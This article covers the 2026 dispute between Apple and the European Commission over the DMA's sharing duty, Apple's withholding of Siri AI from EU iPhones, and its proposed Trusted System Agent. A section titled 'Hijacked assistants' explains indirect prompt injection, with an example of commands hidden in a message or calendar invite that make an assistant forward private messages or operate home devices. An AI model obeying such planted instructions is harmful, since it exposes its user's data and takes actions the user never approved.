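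Other parts of the statement were less accurate. Apple wrote that the DMA's rules "only apply to Apple" even though Samsung sells more phones in Europe. Samsung's phones run Android, and the Commission has designated Google for Android, so the duty to open up the operating system applies to Android too. Apple also said the DMA's penalties were designed to punish companies, but the interoperability decisions it was challenging in court carried no penalty.

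The Commission rejected the call for repeal. Its spokesperson Thomas Régnier said the Commission had no intention of scrapping the law and that Apple had contested every part of it since it took effect. Two weeks before Apple's statement, von der Leyen had told the European Parliament that Europe would always decide its own digital rules. The Commission sent its review of the DMA to the EU's governments in April 2026, according to the cover note to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). The law was still in force when Apple announced its next delay that June.

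## Siri AI and the 2026 dispute with the European Commission

Apple unveiled Siri AI at its developers' conference on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it that autumn. Siri AI can search a user's messages and files for an answer and then carry out tasks inside other apps. Apple had promised similar abilities in 2024 but postponed them everywhere before Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones. Siri AI was the first assistant with deep access to the iPhone for which Apple had to work out how to meet the sharing duty in Article 6(7).

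### What Apple withheld

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) lists the features that iPhone users in the EU will miss, including a new app for returning to earlier conversations, an expanded version of Apple's image recognition tool, new writing tools and a Siri mode in the camera. Siri AI is also unavailable on Apple Watch in the EU, because the watch must be paired with an iPhone that has it. Developers in the EU cannot test their apps with Siri AI on any of these devices.

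EU users do get Siri AI on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated.

According to Apple, EU regulators read the DMA as requiring it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a user's device as soon as Siri AI launches. A rival assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing oversight. In Apple's statement, which does not quote Cook, head of software engineering Craig Federighi blamed the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively" and said Apple had no timeline for an EU launch.

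### The Trusted System Agent

Apple said it had designed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between rival assistants and the iPhone's data and apps. Rival assistants would get the same features as Siri AI, but through Apple's software. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing the intermediary gradually over 18 months.

Apple has published almost nothing about how the intermediary would work. It has not said how much of a user's data a rival would receive, which actions the user would have to approve, or on what grounds Apple could reject an assistant. It also has not said which capabilities rivals would get first and which they would have to wait 18 months for.

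It is also unclear whether Siri AI would go through the same intermediary. If only rivals had to use it, their assistants might respond more slowly or interrupt the user more often than Siri AI. The Commission ruled out that kind of difference in its 2025 decision on connected devices.

The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore discussed the proposal in connection with "malicious compliance", the charge that a company follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Apple's short description of the proposal fits a sensible security layer and a bottleneck equally well, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether the charge is fair.

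### One booking under three arrangements

Suppose a friend messages the user to suggest dinner at a restaurant on Saturday, and the user asks an assistant to make a reservation. The table compares Siri AI, a rival assistant with the access that Apple says the Commission demands, and the same rival under Apple's proposal. The last column is partly inference because Apple has not published the design.

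| Step | Siri AI | Rival with the access Apple describes | Rival using the Trusted System Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the message | Searches an index of the user's messages and other data | Reads the user's messages directly | Asks Apple's intermediary, which passes on the message or part of it |
| Working out what to book | Uses the phone or Private Cloud Compute | Uses whatever servers the rival chooses | Uses the rival's servers, but perhaps with less data |
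| Making the booking | Acts in the restaurant's app | Controls the app itself and can pay without the user watching | Asks the intermediary to act, perhaps after the user approves |
| Resisting a malicious message | Depends on Apple's safeguards | Depends on the rival's safeguards | Depends on both companies' safeguards |

In the first arrangement, the friend's message stays on systems that Apple designed. In the other two, at least part of it will usually reach the rival's servers, because the rival's model has to process it. The Trusted System Agent therefore could not give users of other assistants the privacy that Apple promises for Siri AI, but it could limit how much a rival sees and stop a payment that the user has not approved.

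### The Commission's reply

Commission spokesperson Thomas Régnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prevents the company from introducing new products. He said that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption "instead of trying to find a suitable, compliant solution" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Régnier said that the Commission could not grant one because other AI agents would not have had an equal chance with iPhone users during that time. He compared the request to a driver asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit.

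The European Commission later said in its online Q&A that rivals' access to the iPhone's features is "subject to user consent". According to the Commission, Apple developed no concrete proposal that would comply with the DMA and only asked for an exemption of "18+ months". The Commission considers such an exemption illegal and says it might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market. In August, Lefebvre (2026) remarked in *Siri AI en Europe* that this account was rather different from the one Apple had been repeating since June.

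Apple and the Commission are probably describing the same 18-month plan, in which Apple would have released Siri AI with full access to the iPhone while rivals waited for some of that access. Apple calls this a gradual rollout, while the Commission calls it an exemption because the duty to offer equal access applies from the first day.

The accounts of user control are harder to reconcile. Apple says rivals could act without the user's "ongoing visibility and control", while the Commission says access depends on consent. Both could be true if a user consented once, when setting up the assistant, and the assistant then worked unsupervised. Neither side has said publicly whether the Commission would let Apple require approval for each purchase or message, which is one of the most important questions in the dispute.

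Apple and the Commission contradict each other most directly on what Apple offered. Apple says it proposed several solutions over several months and the Commission rejected them all. The Commission acknowledges no proposal that would have complied with the law. Its wording does not rule out a detailed plan that fell short, but Régnier's remark suggests that Apple had barely tried. Neither side appears to have published the proposals or the correspondence, so outsiders cannot check whether the Trusted System Agent was a finished design or an outline, or why the Commission turned it down.

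### The parallel case on Android

The Commission's case on Google's Android is the best public guide to what it might want from Apple. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other companies' AI assistants the same access to Android as Gemini, Google's own assistant. It sent Google draft measures in April, and the legal deadline for a final, binding decision was 27 July.

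Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes four kinds of access in the draft:

- **Starting the assistant.** A user could open a rival by holding down the home button or speaking its own wake word, as with "Hey Google".
- **Reading the context.** A rival could use the data that apps store in a central index on the phone, including data that Google's own apps share with Gemini.
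- **Taking action.** A rival could carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a table, and change the phone's settings.
- **Using the phone's resources.** A rival could run in the background and use the AI models that Google builds into Android.

The draft supports part of Apple's complaint. Together, these kinds of access would let a third-party assistant read much of what is on a phone and operate its apps, which is close to what Apple says the Commission wants on the iPhone.

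But the draft does not match the most alarming part of Apple's description. It would let rivals control apps "under user supervision" and would require the user's consent. It also includes provisions on system integrity and would allow Google to set eligibility criteria that limit access to companies that behave responsibly. The Commission may have demanded something else of Apple in private, and measures for Android do not bind Apple. Still, it would be odd for the Commission to allow these protections on Android and forbid them on the iPhone under the same article of the law.

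Apple has a better argument about timing. The draft would give Google until 1 January 2027 to open up most of these features, and until July 2027 for part of the work on wake words. Gemini is already on Android phones and would keep its advantage until those deadlines. Apple asked for a period when its own assistant would be ahead, and the Commission said this would be illegal.

The cases differ because Google's assistant was on the market before the proceedings began. Apple could have launched Siri AI and hoped that the Commission would open specification proceedings too, but would have risked a fine. The Commission's Q&A mentions no specification proceedings for Siri AI. If it opened them, the Commission would have to state in writing what access it expects and which safeguards it would accept.

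### Hijacked assistants

Apple's security argument rests on a real weakness in AI assistants. An assistant has to read text that other people wrote, and it may treat something in that text as an instruction from its user. An attacker can therefore hide commands in an email, a web page or an invitation, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. In the restaurant example, the friend's message might contain a hidden command to forward the user's other messages to a stranger.

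Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on commercial assistants since 2023. In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used calendar invitations to make Gemini operate devices in a home. Apple says researchers have shown how hijacked AI systems can steal passwords and photos and permanently alter files, but it does not name a study.

Siri AI has the same weakness, because it reads the same messages and can act in the same apps. Opening the iPhone to many assistants would still add risk, since Apple knows its own safeguards but cannot vouch for those of every rival, and some rivals would probably be easier to fool than Siri AI.

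This research is a good argument for something like the Trusted System Agent. An intermediary could require the user to approve a payment even after an attacker had fooled the assistant. It could also limit an assistant to the one conversation it needs. But the research does not show that Siri AI should have exclusive access to the iPhone while Apple builds that protection.

Apple's approach to the Mac also weakens its case. Mac users can already let other companies' software read their files and control other apps, and Apple is releasing Siri AI on the Mac in the EU. Apple can fairly answer that it has always protected the iPhone more strictly and that people keep more of their private lives on it. Even so, the Mac shows that Apple can accept this kind of access when users control the permissions.

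### Google's role in Siri AI

Fiona Scott Morton, an economist and senior fellow at Bruegel, thinks Apple's privacy argument fails altogether. She points out that users are asking for assistants that can read their emails, check their bank balances and answer their messages. She also says that Apple has in effect already let Google offer AI services on the iPhone, because Siri AI runs on Google's Gemini models. She adds that Apple could set standards that other companies must meet before they get access.

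The point about Gemini is strongest as an argument about competition. Apple and Google announced their partnership in January 2026, and press reports put Apple's payments at about $1 billion a year. If only Siri AI had deep access to the iPhone and only Gemini had deep access to Android, Google's models would power the best-placed assistant on nearly every phone in Europe. Most people carry one phone, so a rival assistant that cannot work properly on it has no other way to reach them. Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate the partnership separately.

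She also argues that Article 6(7) still applies to Siri AI when it uses Google's models, because Siri reaches the phone's features through iOS, which Apple controls.

The Gemini point is a weaker answer to the privacy concern. Apple licenses Google's models, but says it controls how they handle personal data and discards the data afterwards. An independent assistant would normally process the data on its own company's servers and under that company's rules. The user's request doesn't resolve the privacy concern either, because people who ask for a booking have not agreed to let a company keep their messages, and their friends have not agreed to any use of those messages.

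Scott Morton's suggestion of standards is more persuasive. The DMA's integrity exception and the eligibility criteria in the Android draft leave some room for them. Apple could, for example, require independent security tests and limits on how long a company keeps data. The Commission would still have to accept those conditions, and Apple says the Commission has accepted nothing so far.

Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, defended the company's position in an interview with the French site Numerama. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* includes a machine translation of part of the article. According to the translated passage, Siri AI indexes all the user's communications and data by meaning so that it can find things when asked. Apple suggests that advertisers would use AI to extract this data if the EU forced the company to open the system.

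The index justifies caution because it gathers in one place data that is otherwise scattered across many apps. Apple's concern has a basis, since the Android draft would open a similar store of data to rivals. However, an advertiser would need the user's consent and would have to obey the GDPR. Apple could also let rivals query the index without giving them a copy, and it may intend the Trusted System Agent to do this.

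Apple also has money at stake, because a user who prefers a rival assistant has one less reason to pay for iCloud+, its paid storage service. When Apple released Siri AI in September, it limited the use of some features and offered higher limits with most iCloud+ plans. PhoneArena's *Siri's biggest change in a decade is here* noted that this was the first time Apple had tied a Siri ability to a subscription tier.

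Scott Morton expects that Apple will not want to keep Siri AI out of the EU for long, and that it may lose European customers if Android phones offer a choice of capable assistants.

### Apple's quieter approach to China

Siri AI is also missing in China, Chen (2026) reported in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* on the day of the announcement. Federighi said during the conference's opening presentation that the features would not be available there while Apple worked through regulatory requirements. PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* noted that Apple had issued a detailed press release about the EU but not about China. In September, the small print for Apple Intelligence still excluded China.

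China requires companies to register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, so Apple needs official clearance to launch there. In the EU, Apple needs no permission but has to give rivals equivalent access. It therefore has more control over the timing in the EU, although it complained more loudly there.

Apple probably criticizes the EU more openly than China because it has more to gain from doing so. EU officials answer to elected governments, the Commission reviews the DMA regularly, and Apple can challenge its decisions in court. Public criticism of the Chinese government would be less likely to change the rules and could endanger Apple's sales and manufacturing there, so Apple's silence about China is poor evidence that it finds Chinese rules more acceptable.

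### From Cook's call to December 2026

Cook, who was still chief executive, took up the dispute himself on 30 June, three weeks after the announcement, in a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Commission described the call as a "constructive exchange on topics of common interest, on which the work continues". Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* also reported that the Commission confirmed the call. Cook's remarks to Virkkunen are not public. The Next Web noted that neither side gave details of what they had agreed, and that the wording suggested very little.

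Apple released a test version of Siri AI in English outside the EU and China on 14 September, two weeks after John Ternus became chief executive. On 26 October it added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, but AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported that EU users were still excluded. Three of the new languages are official EU languages, as is English, so language cannot explain the delay this time.

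Ternus appears to have said nothing in public about the dispute, and Apple's position has not visibly changed since he took over. Apple's Irish website describes Siri AI as "not initially available" in the EU on the iPhone, iPad and Watch, which suggests that Apple still expects to launch it there. Apple did not announce an EU launch on those devices in any headline it published between the September release and mid-November. In early December 2026, almost six months after Apple announced Siri AI, it still appears to be unavailable on iPhones in the EU.
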